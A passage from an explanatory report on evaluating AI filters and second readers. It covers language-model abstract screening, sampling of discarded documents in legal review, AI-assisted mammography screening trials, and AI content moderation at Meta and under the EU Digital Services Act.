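| Llama 3.1, five reviews | 90% to 100% | 62% to 97% of screening |
| Qwen 2.5, five reviews | 77% to 89% | 76% to 99% of screening |
| GPT-4o, studies in the final anhedonia review | 100% | 65% to 85% of screening |
| GPT-4o, all abstracts that people had let through | 58% to 100% | The same |
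| Prompts with the highest sensitivity | 98.8% | About 1 week of a 67-week review |
| Prompts with the best balance of sensitivity and precision | 72.2% | More than 8 weeks of a 67-week review |

The two GPT-4o rows differ because people let doubtful abstracts through and exclude many of them later, after reading the full text. Rejecting those papers early does no harm, so the first row matters more. The highest figures are less certain than they look because, with only 20 qualifying studies, each missed study lowers sensitivity by five percentage points.

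Language models did much worse in *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), where 46 of their 54 classifications missed more than half of the relevant papers. The models included small open ones, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so this is weak evidence about the best current models, but a team can't assume that every language model is good enough for this work.

Newer models aren't automatically better filters. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) reports sensitivities of 93.2%, 94.6%, 91.1% and 88.9% for four successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash, 3.5 to 3.8. The last two were the most precise, at 66% and 72%, because they had become stricter. That helps in many tasks but is a drawback in a first-pass filter. When the researchers lowered the threshold for version 3.8 to 0.05, its sensitivity rose to 97.5% and its precision fell to 39%. A team that upgrades its model therefore needs to set the threshold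 again, even if the new model is better in other ways.

### Why the filter should let too much through

A false alarm from a filter adds only one document to read, and the reader usually corrects the mistake, but nobody catches it when the filter misses a relevant document. Teams therefore tune filters for high sensitivity and accept low precision.

Still, highly sensitive prompts can save people little reading. The prompts that caught 98.8% of relevant papers discarded only 8.7% of the irrelevant ones, so people still had to read nearly everything. The best-balanced prompts saved over eight weeks but missed more than a quarter of the relevant papers. *LLM4SCREENLIT* treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm in one example, and recommends that the people who depend on a review set the ratio. At ten to one, someone should read any paper that has more than about a 9% chance of being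 relevant.

Another way to raise sensitivity is to discard a document only if two models reject it. In the *TiAb Review Plugin* tests, combining two cheap models this way caught 95.4% of relevant records, 1.8 percentage points more than one of them alone. The gain is small, as one would expect from models that tend to make the same mistakes.

### Misses that nobody sees

A filter's unseen misses tend to cluster, because a model that fails on one unusual document will probably fail on others like it.

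Keeling and colleagues tested an AI tool on documents from a closed regulatory matter. The tool read only the text extracted from each file. Before the test, they had to remove about 6% of the documents because the text was missing, too short or too long. The tool also returned an error on 16 of the 1,600 documents it received, and nine of these were relevant, a higher share than in the sample as a whole. For one legal issue, which came up mostly in spreadsheets and charts, the AI tagged only 13 of the 57 documents that human reviewers had tagged. It also couldn't interpret checklists, because the extracted text doesn't show which boxes are ticked.

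A filter's average sensitivity doesn't show which kinds of document it misses. A filter with a sensitivity of 90% might miss one relevant email in ten at random, or it might miss every relevant spreadsheet. The second is probably worse in a lawsuit, because the content of a missed email often turns up again in a reply, while a spreadsheet may be the only record of its numbers. The simplest precaution is to send file types the tool reads badly straight to people, along with any file that gives an error.

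Misses also accumulate when one filter follows another. If a keyword search finds 50% of the relevant documents and the AI then keeps 70% of those, the two steps together find 35%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives this example and calls the 50% generous for search terms. So a good score for the AI on the documents it received, as in LinkedIn's workflow, doesn't show how many relevant documents the search terms had already removed.

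### Checking the discard pile

Lawyers call an audit sample of the discard pile an elusion test.

In the example of 10,000 cases, the AI flags 1,160 and discards 8,840. Suppose people read a random sample of 1,500 discarded cases and find three positives. That is 0.2% of the sample, which implies about 18 positives in the whole pile:

3 / 1,500 × 8,840 ≈ 18

Three is a small number, so the estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 missed positives to about 52. If the flagged cases contain 180 positives, that puts the filter's sensitivity between about 78% (180/232) and 98% (180/184). The best single estimate is 91%, close to the true 90%, but after reading 1,500 cases the team still can't tell whether its filter is mediocre or excellent.

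If a sample of *n* cases contains no positives, the rule of three puts the share of positives in the pile at no more than 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This works because, if the true share is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* cases without a positive is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If a sample of 1,500 contains no positives, the limit is 0.2%, or 18 missed cases in a pile of 8,840, and the filter's sensitivity is at least about 91%. If the sample has only 300 cases, the limit is 1%, or 88 missed cases, so sensitivity could be as low as 67%.

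People often misread this percentage as the share of relevant documents that the filter missed. If 1% of the discarded documents are relevant, the filter may have missed far more than 1% of the relevant ones, because the discard pile can be huge compared with the number of relevant documents. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with a million documents, 100,000 of them relevant. The review discards 900,000 documents, 5% of which are relevant. It therefore misses 45,000 relevant documents and finds only 55% of them.

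A bigger problem is that relevant documents also get lost after the filter, when the people reading the flagged ones reject them by mistake. In the 10,000-case example, these people confirm 202 cases, of which 153 are truly positive and 49 are false alarms. A team that samples only the discard pile would estimate its sensitivity as follows:

202 / (202 + 18) ≈ 92%

The true figure for the whole process is 153 of 200, or 76.5%. The calculation counts the false alarms as successes and leaves out 27 positives that people read and rejected. Sampling the 958 cases that readers rejected, which include those 27, would have revealed the problem.

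Redgrave's opioid test was an extreme case of this. The conventional review's check found nothing relevant in its sample of the discard pile, so the software reported 100% sensitivity. The expert estimated 64% from a random sample of the whole collection. The junior reviewers had wrongly rejected many of the documents the software showed them, and the software then learned from those rejections. ACEDS also cites a 2024 comparison by O'Halloran, Grossman and others in which checking only the discard pile overstated sensitivity by 16 to 36 percentage points. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, advises plaintiffs, who gain from stricter checks, but the arithmetic is correct.

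Some judges have accepted the argument. In lawsuits over insulin prices and sexual assaults on Uber passengers, the courts rejected proposals to sample only the discard pile. They required samples of the documents that reviewers had accepted, those they had rejected, and those nobody had read. These orders settled how a party would validate its process, but the LinkedIn plaintiffs were asking for results without such a requirement. The best time to negotiate the check is therefore before the review starts.

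As with any labelled sample, the people who read these documents shouldn't see the original decisions at first. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest a second pass in which the readers see the original decision wherever they disagreed with it. The readers may then change their minds, and they log each change.

If the check finds too many misses, the team can lower the cut-off, revise the instructions to the model, or have people read more of the pile. It should also look at what the missed documents have in common. If three of them are spreadsheets, there are probably more, and searching the pile for spreadsheets will probably find them faster than reading further down the ranking. The team then needs a new random sample to check the result, because it used the first one to make these changes.

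### What Cochrane and its partners require

Systematic reviewers have no opposing side to demand such checks, so the standards come from the organizations that publish reviews. In October 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence issued a joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*. It permits AI but makes reviewers responsible for the result, including the decision to use AI at all. They must report any AI use that makes or suggests judgments, including filters that reject abstracts. Cochrane adds that reviewers must ensure that AI doesn't compromise a review's rigor.

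The four organizations also support the RAISE ("Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis") recommendations, under which developers should publish enough about their tools for authors to judge whether they could and should use them.

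## Adding AI as a second reader in screening

Two people usually screen each abstract for a systematic review, and most European breast screening programs also have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* explains that two readers catch more cancers than one, but that several countries are short of breast radiologists. More than 99% of the women screened don't have cancer. Researchers have tried most of the ways to hand some of this reading to AI. They can compare these workflows on the same task because biopsies and cancer registries later show which women had cancer.

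### Double reading and arbitration

In double reading, each radiologist decides whether the woman needs more tests. If neither sees anything suspicious, she gets a normal result. If either does, the scan may go to arbitration, where two or more radiologists usually look at it together and decide whether to call her back.

Programs differ in which scans they arbitrate. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied two London centers, one that arbitrates only the scans readers disagree on (3.9%) and one that arbitrates every scan either reader flags (11.3%). In the Swedish program that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the readers aren't independent, because the second radiologist sees the first one's answer.

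Consensus meetings remove most of the false alarms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women in Germany. For every 1,000 women, radiologists discussed about 118 scans at a consensus meeting, called back 42 women, took biopsies from 10 and found 6 cancers.

Most studies report cancers detected per 1,000 women, because nobody knows at first how many cancers the readers missed. Many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, and some are later diagnosed as interval cancers, which are cancers found after a normal result and before the next screening. Measuring sensitivity therefore takes years of follow-up.

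### Where the AI can go

| Variant | What the AI does | What people still read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement reader | Gives one of the two answers on every scan | Every scan once, plus arbitration |
| Allocation | Decides by risk score whether one or two people read | Every scan at least once |
| Automatic clearing | Gives the lowest-risk scans a normal result | The rest, once or twice |
| Automatic callback | Calls back women with the highest-risk scans, usually alongside automatic clearing | The scans in between |
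| Visible marks | Points out suspicious spots but has no vote | Every scan, as before |
| Supporting reader | Counts as the second reader only if it agrees with the first | Every scan once, and disputed scans twice |
| Extra reader | Flags scans that the human readers passed | Every scan twice, plus the flagged ones again |

Automatic clearing is a first-pass filter, and allocation is a form of routing. In medical papers, "triage" often refers to automatic clearing, allocation, and automatic callback alike.

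*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million screening examinations. Most of the studies were simulations, in which researchers ran an AI on old scans and worked out what would have happened if it had been used. The table compares each group of designs with conventional reading and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

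| Design | Cancers detected | Callbacks | Initial human reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | 2% more (2% fewer to 7% more) | 11% fewer (4% to 18% fewer) | 44% to 70% fewer |
| AI replaces one reader | 2% fewer (8% fewer to 5% more) | 12% more (10% fewer to 39% more) | Usually 50% fewer |
| Visible marks | 31% more (10% fewer to 91% more) | 3% fewer (28% fewer to 31% more) | No change |

Triage looks best, but its detection rate held steady partly because the researchers chose thresholds that would preserve each program's past sensitivity. The range for initial reads leaves out an older US study in which the AI cleared only 19% of scans. The result for visible marks comes from just two studies.

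When the AI in a simulation flags a scan that both radiologists cleared, researchers can't tell whether it was right unless a cancer appeared later, because nobody did a biopsy at the time. Researchers also can't observe how the radiologists would have behaved if they had known the AI's answer.

### When the AI replaces a radiologist

The effect on callbacks depends on how the program combines the AI's and the radiologist's answers. Sossavi and colleagues include a German simulation of 17,884 examinations that used the "either" rule, under which a woman gets a callback if the AI or the radiologist flags her scan. Callbacks rose from 13.4% to 25.5% of women. The 2,161 additional callbacks found no additional cancers, and the total stayed at 115.

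That is the most callbacks the rule could have produced, because the researchers didn't simulate a consensus meeting that might have dismissed some of them. The same rule did much better in a Turkish simulation, where callbacks fell from 6.3% to 6.1% and detection rose from 3.7 to 4.6 per 1,000, though chance could explain both changes. The researchers in that study chose the AI's threshold after seeing its results on the same data, which tends to make an AI look better than it is. The "either" rule doesn't always double callbacks, but it gives nobody a chance to correct an AI that flags too many cases.

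With arbitration, the results are better. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study published in 2023, two radiologists and an AI independently read the scans of 55,581 women. Scans that any of them flagged went to a consensus discussion. The researchers could therefore compare several combinations of initial readers on the same women:

| Initial readers | Cancers per 1,000 women | Callbacks | Change in arbitration |
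| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93% | – |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4.70 | 2.80% | 21% less |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 4.84 | 3.1% | 38% more |
| AI only | 4.43 | 1.55% | Not reported |

One radiologist and the AI did at least as well as two radiologists, with half the initial human reads. Adding the AI to both radiologists found a few more cancers but saved no reading and required more arbitration. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that, among women called back after the consensus discussion, cancer was more common when the AI had flagged the scan than when a radiologist had.

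### The work that moves to arbitration

ScreenTrustCAD's fall in arbitration is unusual. In most of the simulations Sossavi and colleagues collected, the AI disagreed with the remaining radiologist more often than a second radiologist had. Arbitration rose by 270% in one large study in the UK and Hungary, and by 305% in an Australian one. Raising the threshold so that the AI flagged fewer scans reduced the Australian increase to 113%.

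These simulations also relied on guesses about what the arbiters would decide. Warren and colleagues instead asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate 8,732 old cases. Replacing the second radiologist with Google's AI raised arbitration from 3.9% to 9.4% of scans at the center that arbitrates only disagreements. The rise was smaller at the other center, from 11.3% to 13.8%, because it already arbitrated every scan that either reader flagged.

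Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single read, and they put the net saving in reading time at 36% and 44%. But these percentages compare the saving with the initial reads alone. The total should also include the arbitration that the centers did before they had AI. For the first center, measured in single reads, that gives:

before: 46,038 + 5 × 891 = 50,493

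after: 23,019 + 5 × 2,158 = 33,809

The saving is then 33%, and the same calculation for the other center gives 34%. A program that needs half as many initial reads and so budgets for half the radiologist time will run short, especially if only its senior staff can arbitrate.

Arbitration also eliminated much of the improvement from adding the AI. Before arbitration, the radiologist or the AI had flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared as interval cancers, compared with 15% for two radiologists. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%. The arbiters had some reason to overrule the AI, which hadn't marked the cancer correctly in 36 of the 84 overruled cancer cases with a known location and couldn't compare a scan with the woman's earlier ones. They also dismissed 74% of its false alarms.

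This may be why simulations can overestimate detection too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested the same version of Google's AI and simulated a 17.7% rise in detection when the AI replaced the second reader. With real arbiters, detection rose from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. The samples differed, so arbitration may not explain the whole gap.

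### Using the AI only when it agrees

One way to avoid the extra arbitration is to make the AI a supporting reader. If it agrees with the first radiologist, its answer counts as the second reading. If it disagrees, a second radiologist reads the scan, which goes to arbitration only if the two radiologists disagree.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Supporting Reader in Breast Screening*, Ng, Glocker and colleagues (2023) simulated this design on 280,594 cases from seven sites. The AI agreed with the first radiologist on 245,395 of them, so second human reads fell by 87%. Arbitration was needed in 2% of cases, compared with 13% when the AI replaced the second reader outright. This doesn't mean that the design needs less arbitration than two radiologists do.

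The 13% of cases that go straight to arbitration with a replacement reader are the same 35,199 cases that first get an ordinary second read with a supporting reader. After that read, 5,056 still need arbitration. If one arbitration again counts as five reads, these cases require the equivalent of about 176,000 reads with a replacement reader and about 60,000 with a supporting reader.

The simulation's weak point is its treatment of the second radiologist, who would read only disputed scans. It used answers that radiologists had given while reading an ordinary mix of scans, nearly all of them normal. Radiologists who knew that each scan was disputed might become more suspicious, or they might learn to side with the first reader.

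France's program suits a similar design because it gives a second reading only to scans that the first radiologist considers normal or benign. According to a trial listing on Syfrah, researchers tested whether AI could remove the lowest-risk scans from that second reading. Murphy (2026), in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, reports the results for 55,589 mammograms. The AI rated 76.6% of them low risk, so second reads could fall by about that much. Twelve women turned out to have cancer after an additional callback, and the AI had rated one of them low risk. A French prospective trial listed on Syfrah applies the same idea to new patients.

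### When the AI decides how many people read

The strongest evidence on any of these workflows comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or reading with AI. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the others. Among the first 80,000 women, 92% of scans in the AI group needed only one reader.

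Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, counted 61,248 readings with AI, 44% fewer than the 109,692 without it. The radiologists with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group. They called back 1,110 women instead of 1,027, but almost all the difference was women who had cancer, as there were 772 false alarms with AI and 765 without.

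The final results appeared in January 2026, after two years of follow-up. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial's aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it succeeded, since the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of interval cancers, 82 and 93, so sensitivity can be worked out:

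with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) ≈ 80.5%

without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) ≈ 73.8%

Most of this improvement comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, which could be chance. That difference should have been far larger if all the additional cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years. Radiologists would probably have found some of the additional cancers at the next screening, and some might never have harmed anyone. But 53 of the 76 were invasive, and the AI group had no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive cancers that cause most concern about overtreatment.

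MASAI can't separate the effect of allocation from that of the other help the radiologists got. They saw every scan's risk score, and for scans that scored 8 or more, they could switch on marks around suspicious spots after a first look. They were also instructed to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the scan was an obvious false alarm. Having fewer people read the scans can't by itself explain why the radiologists found more cancers, so the scores, the marks or the instruction must have helped. We shouldn't expect MASAI's results from a program that copies only the allocation and hides the scores and marks.

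Lång and colleagues chose this combination to exploit the AI's influence on radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on scans they knew to be low risk and to miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The trial took place at a single reading center with mostly experienced radiologists, and those with two years' experience or less weren't allowed to read alone.

Many Swedish regions have started to use AI in screening, according to Lund University. The Capital Region of Denmark has also used AI to reduce double reading. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection there rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the change, while callbacks fell by about 20% and reading workload by 33.5%. These figures compare two periods, so other changes in the program may have contributed.

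### Alerts after a first judgment

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, kept two human readers and used AI to help them. The AI tagged 57% of scans as normal in the worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious scans. If a radiologist called one of these normal, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change or keep the answer.

In the AI group, where at least one of the two radiologists used the AI software, the alert appeared for 2,233 of 260,739 women. Radiologists changed their answer for 1,077 of them, and 204 turned out to have cancer. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women screened, close to the difference of 1.0 per 1,000 in detection rates (6.7 with AI and 5.7 without). Callback rates were nearly equal, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

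These rates depend on a large statistical correction, because PRAIM wasn't a randomized trial. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, and some used it mainly for scans already tagged normal. Before the correction, the callback rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without it, and the detection rates, 6.4 and 6.0, were closer together than the corrected ones. The researchers checked the correction in several ways and got similar results, but a corrected comparison is still weaker evidence than a randomized one. More than half of the additional cancers detected were non-invasive, so the benefit to the women is less certain than the detection rate suggests.

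PRAIM doesn't show how much time AI saves. Sossavi and colleagues write that reading time fell by 43%, from 67 to 39 seconds, but 67 seconds is the average for scans without a "normal" tag and 39 seconds is the average for scans with one. Radiologists would presumably have read the tagged scans faster anyway, because they are easier.

### Scans that nobody reads

Judging by MASAI's first results, AI could remove much more of the reading. Lång and colleagues report that 30,464 of the 39,996 women in the AI group had scores from 1 to 7, and that radiologists found only six cancers among them. Clearing these scans automatically would have removed about two-thirds of the remaining reads but missed six of the group's 244 detected cancers. Some programs might accept that, particularly if radiologists could use the time saved to find more than six cancers elsewhere.

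*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared two workflows in a Spanish trial of 31,301 women: ordinary double reading, and one in which AI automatically cleared low-risk scans and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. With the AI workflow, radiologists had 63.6% less work and detected 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. But Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that callbacks rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, so the workflow failed the trial's test for staying close to the old rate. There were about seven additional callbacks for each additional cancer detected. As in MASAI, the higher detection must come from the AI's help with the scans people still read, since clearing scans finds no cancers.

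Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal in PRAIM. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and callbacks 15% lower. The number of reads would have fallen by 57%, but reading time would have fallen less because scans tagged normal are quick to read. In the AI group, they made up 59% of scans but only about 46% of reading time.

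Automatic callbacks are harder to justify. In the first MASAI results, the AI put 490 women in its highest-risk group. Radiologists called back 189 of them, and 136 had cancer. Calling back all 490 would have added 301 callbacks, increasing the AI group's total by about a third. A stricter threshold would avoid many of these, but it would also leave fewer scans for the AI to decide. Still, Sossavi and colleagues mention a simulation on nearly 1.9 million examinations in which combining automatic callbacks with automatic clearing cut reading by 84% and raised detection by 8.3%. *AI hybrid model reduces radiologist workload in breast cancer screening* (Iversen, 2025) describes a Dutch variant that uses the AI's uncertainty as well as its risk score.

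### Seventeen workflows on the same women

Most trials can test only one or two workflows. In the GEMINI study, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, compared 17 on the same 10,889 women around Aberdeen, Scotland. All the women got ordinary double reading, and the AI ran in the background. Only one workflow was live: if the AI flagged a scan that the radiologists had passed, people reviewed it again. The researchers simulated the rest, using several thresholds. Four of the workflows show the trade-offs:

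| Workflow | Cancers, compared with 106 in double reading | Callbacks | Human reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra review of scans that only the AI flagged (live) | 11 more | 11.3% more | 6% more |
| AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | 1 fewer | 5.8% fewer | 44% fewer |
| AI replaces the second reader only when both call the scan normal | No change | 12.2% fewer | 37% fewer |
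| The previous workflow plus the extra review | 11 more | 0.8% fewer | 31% fewer |

The two middle rows differ mainly in what happens when the first radiologist and the AI both flag a scan for a callback. If their agreement is enough to call the patient back, the program saves more reading, but no second radiologist can object. Keeping a second human reader for these scans saves less reading but avoids more unnecessary callbacks.

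The extra review covered 1,345 scans and led to 55 callbacks. Most reviews took 30 seconds or less. Four of the 11 additional cancers were in scans that had already been through arbitration, so the AI's flag made radiologists reconsider a decision several of them had already made.

The last workflow does well on all three measures, but its saving depends on how many people do the extra review. The saving is 31% with one person per scan, 25% with two, and 19% with three. GEMINI also has no results on interval cancers yet. In the simulated workflows, nobody could observe whether radiologists would read differently if they knew the AI might be the only other reader.

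The savings apply only to scans that the AI can handle. In GEMINI, about 10% of scans fell outside the AI's limits, and in Warren and colleagues' study almost 9% did, including those of women with breast implants. In the first MASAI results, fewer than 1% of scans lacked an AI score. Two radiologists still have to read these scans, so a program that buys an AI that excludes more scans has to keep staffing part of its old workflow.

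## Having people review what AI flags

In most of the breast screening designs, a person still looks at every scan, but a large social media platform has too many posts for that. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), users produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. AI checks the posts, and people review only those that the AI or users have flagged.

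### The path of a post

Platforms differ in the details, but a typical post goes through these steps:

1. Software computes a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of each image or video and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known illegal material. If one matches, the post comes down.
2. An AI system scores the remaining posts for how likely they are to break each rule.
3. The platform automatically removes posts that score above an upper threshold.
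4. Posts that score between the upper threshold and a lower one go into a queue for human review.
5. Posts below the lower threshold stay up, and nobody looks at them.
6. If a user reports a post that stayed up, the platform judges it again, often with AI first.
7. An author whose post came down can appeal, and so, on many platforms, can a user whose report the platform rejected.

The first and oldest step is hash matching, which finds copies of files already on a list. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a two-part article for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, write that platforms have used it for many years against child sexual abuse images and terrorist content. It finds copies reliably but ignores context, so an execution video that a human rights archive preserves as evidence can match too. If a harmless image is listed by mistake,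 every copy of it is taken down.

### Which post people read first

A simple way to combine severity, spread and likelihood, the three factors in Meta's ranking, is to multiply them:

priority = chance of a violation × severity × expected further views

Suppose a post is 90% likely to be spam, has a severity of 1, and will get 1,000 more views. Multiplying these gives a priority of 900. A possible death threat with a 30% chance of being real, a severity of 50, and 200 more views has a priority of 3,000, so reviewers read it first, although it is probably harmless. Sorting the queue this way prevents more harm than sorting by likelihood alone, but reviewers working from the top find fewer violations per hour.

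In a hospital study, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore read the same 1,054 chest X-rays twice. They read them first in order of arrival and then, after a four-week break, in an order set by AI, with the most urgent first. With the AI ordering, the median time from the start of a session to the finished report fell from 563 minutes to 19 for critical scans, and from 672 to 64 for normal ones.

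Reordering can't explain most of this, because moving some scans forward pushes others back, and here every group got faster. The second time, the radiologists also had to use a tool that drafted reports from the AI's findings, and the median time spent on each report fell from two minutes to about half a minute. The researchers couldn't separate the two effects. Comparing the groups within each session gives a better idea of what reordering did. Without AI, critical scans took 84% as long as normal ones, a difference that could be due to chance. With AI, they took 29% as long. But only 28 scans were critical, and the study didn't assess whether the reports were accurate.

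### Why most flagged posts are harmless

In the example of 10,000 cases, 200 are positive, and an AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 1,160. If the cases are posts, only 180 of the flagged ones break the rules:

precision = 180 / 1,160 ≈ 15.5%

The AI wrongly flags only one harmless post in ten, but there are 49 times as many harmless posts as violations. If the platform removed everything the AI flagged, it would take down 980 harmless posts along with the 180 violations. If people review the flagged posts instead, they read more than six posts for every violation.

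Automatically removing the highest-scoring posts reduces this work. Suppose the platform removes the top 100 without review, and 95 of them are violations. People then judge the other 1,060 flagged posts with the same accuracy as before (85% sensitivity and 95% specificity).

| Group | Posts | Violations | Rightly removed | Wrongly removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic removal | 100 | 95 | 95 | 5 |
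| Human review | 1,060 | 85 | 72 | 49 |
| No action | 8,840 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 167 | 54 |

Only 8% of the posts in the human queue now break the rules, because the AI has already removed the obvious violations. Reviewers have to stay alert through about 12 posts to find one violation. They also make 49 of the 54 wrongful removals, but they review the harder posts, so this doesn't show that they are worse judges than the AI.

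Many kinds of violation are much rarer than 2%. Meta put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16% in late 2025. That figure is a share of views and covers only what Meta failed to remove in time, so the share among new posts may be higher. If 15 posts in 10,000 broke the rules, the same AI would have a precision of just over 1%. To reach 90% precision while catching as many violations, it could wrongly flag only one or two of the 9,985 harmless posts.

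### Violations that nobody flags

The 20 violations in the "no action" group stay up unless a user reports them or they turn up in an audit sample. Reports depend on who sees the post. A threat posted in a group whose members approve of it may go unreported, while an unpopular but permitted political opinion may get hundreds of reports.

An audit sample doesn't have this bias, but if only 15 posts in 10,000 break the rules, a sample of 1,500 unflagged posts will usually contain no violations. Platforms can sample views instead of posts, so that widely seen posts come up more often and the sample reflects how much harmful material users saw.

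The estimate also depends on who labels the sample. The measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organizes their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. The company is also starting to use AI to measure prevalence. If that AI misses the same violating posts as the AI that enforces the rules, the estimate will leave them out too.

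### Meta's shift to AI review

In June 2026, the Financial Times reported on Meta's plans to have AI do most of its content review. *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of the report, says that language models took over about half of human review requests in 2025 and that Meta wants them to handle more than 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Hutchinson also summarizes the report, but dates the 50% to June 2026 and applies the 90% target to all content review. According to The Decoder, Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year, but the company disputes the cost argument and points to the quality of the new systems.

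Meta (2026) had announced the shift in March. It promised to deploy the new systems only where they consistently did better than its current methods, and to rely less on outside contractors. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta also gave results from early tests:

- The systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.
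- They caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%.
- Views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

The first result shows that the AI adds something to human review, but not how many scams both miss. The fall in reports is ambiguous because users may report less for other reasons. The fall in views is more useful because it measures what users saw, though it depends on Meta correctly identifying the bad ads.

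In Meta's later averages, the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. These gains are much smaller than those for sexual solicitation. If the tests are comparable, the AI's gains on some other rules must be much smaller too, and it may do worse than people on a few of them. If people get 10% of removals wrong, the AI would still get 8.7% wrong, which would remove a lot of lawful speech at Meta's scale.

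The models' measured accuracy also depends on what Meta counts as a correct answer. The Decoder reports that the models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. If Meta also scores them against such decisions, a model that copies the reviewers' habitual errors will look accurate.

The complaints from Meta employees that the Guardian published on November 25, 2026, are a different kind of evidence. They concern wrongful removals and languages other than English. Dupré reports that one employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Employees also said users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed. Insiders can identify failures that don't show up in an average, but they can't tell us how common these are. People who deal with complaints see mostly mistakes, and some may fear for their own jobs.

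Even if the AI made fewer mistakes than people in every language, more users could be left with wrongly removed posts after complaints are handled. Suppose people wrongly removed 1,000 posts and the platform restored 30% of them after complaints, leaving 700. An AI that made 13% fewer mistakes would wrongly remove 870. If the platform restored only 15% of those because fewer staff handled complaints, about 740 would remain.

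An outside researcher could test Meta's claim with a blindly labelled random sample of posts in each language. Meta hasn't published results of this kind.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, an EU law, makes platforms publish figures on their moderation. These include the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems, according to the European Commission. Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a common template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first reports in this format, which cover the second half of 2025.

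The reports give accuracy (the share of all decisions that are right), precision and sensitivity. If a platform measured all three on the same set of posts, it is possible to work out what share of those posts were violations:

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × sensitivity + sensitivity / precision)

The formula works because every error is either a missed violation or a false alarm, and sensitivity and precision give the number of each per violation. The last column of the table shows the result.

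| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity | Violations among tested posts (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 75% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible (over 100%) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
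| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube (user posts) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

The platforms evidently measured different things. Facebook's figures are consistent with a test on ordinary posts, where violations are rare, and TikTok's with a test on posts that nearly all broke the rules. Facebook's sensitivity of 52% therefore doesn't show that its AI is worse than TikTok's. Snapchat's three figures can't all come from the same set of posts.

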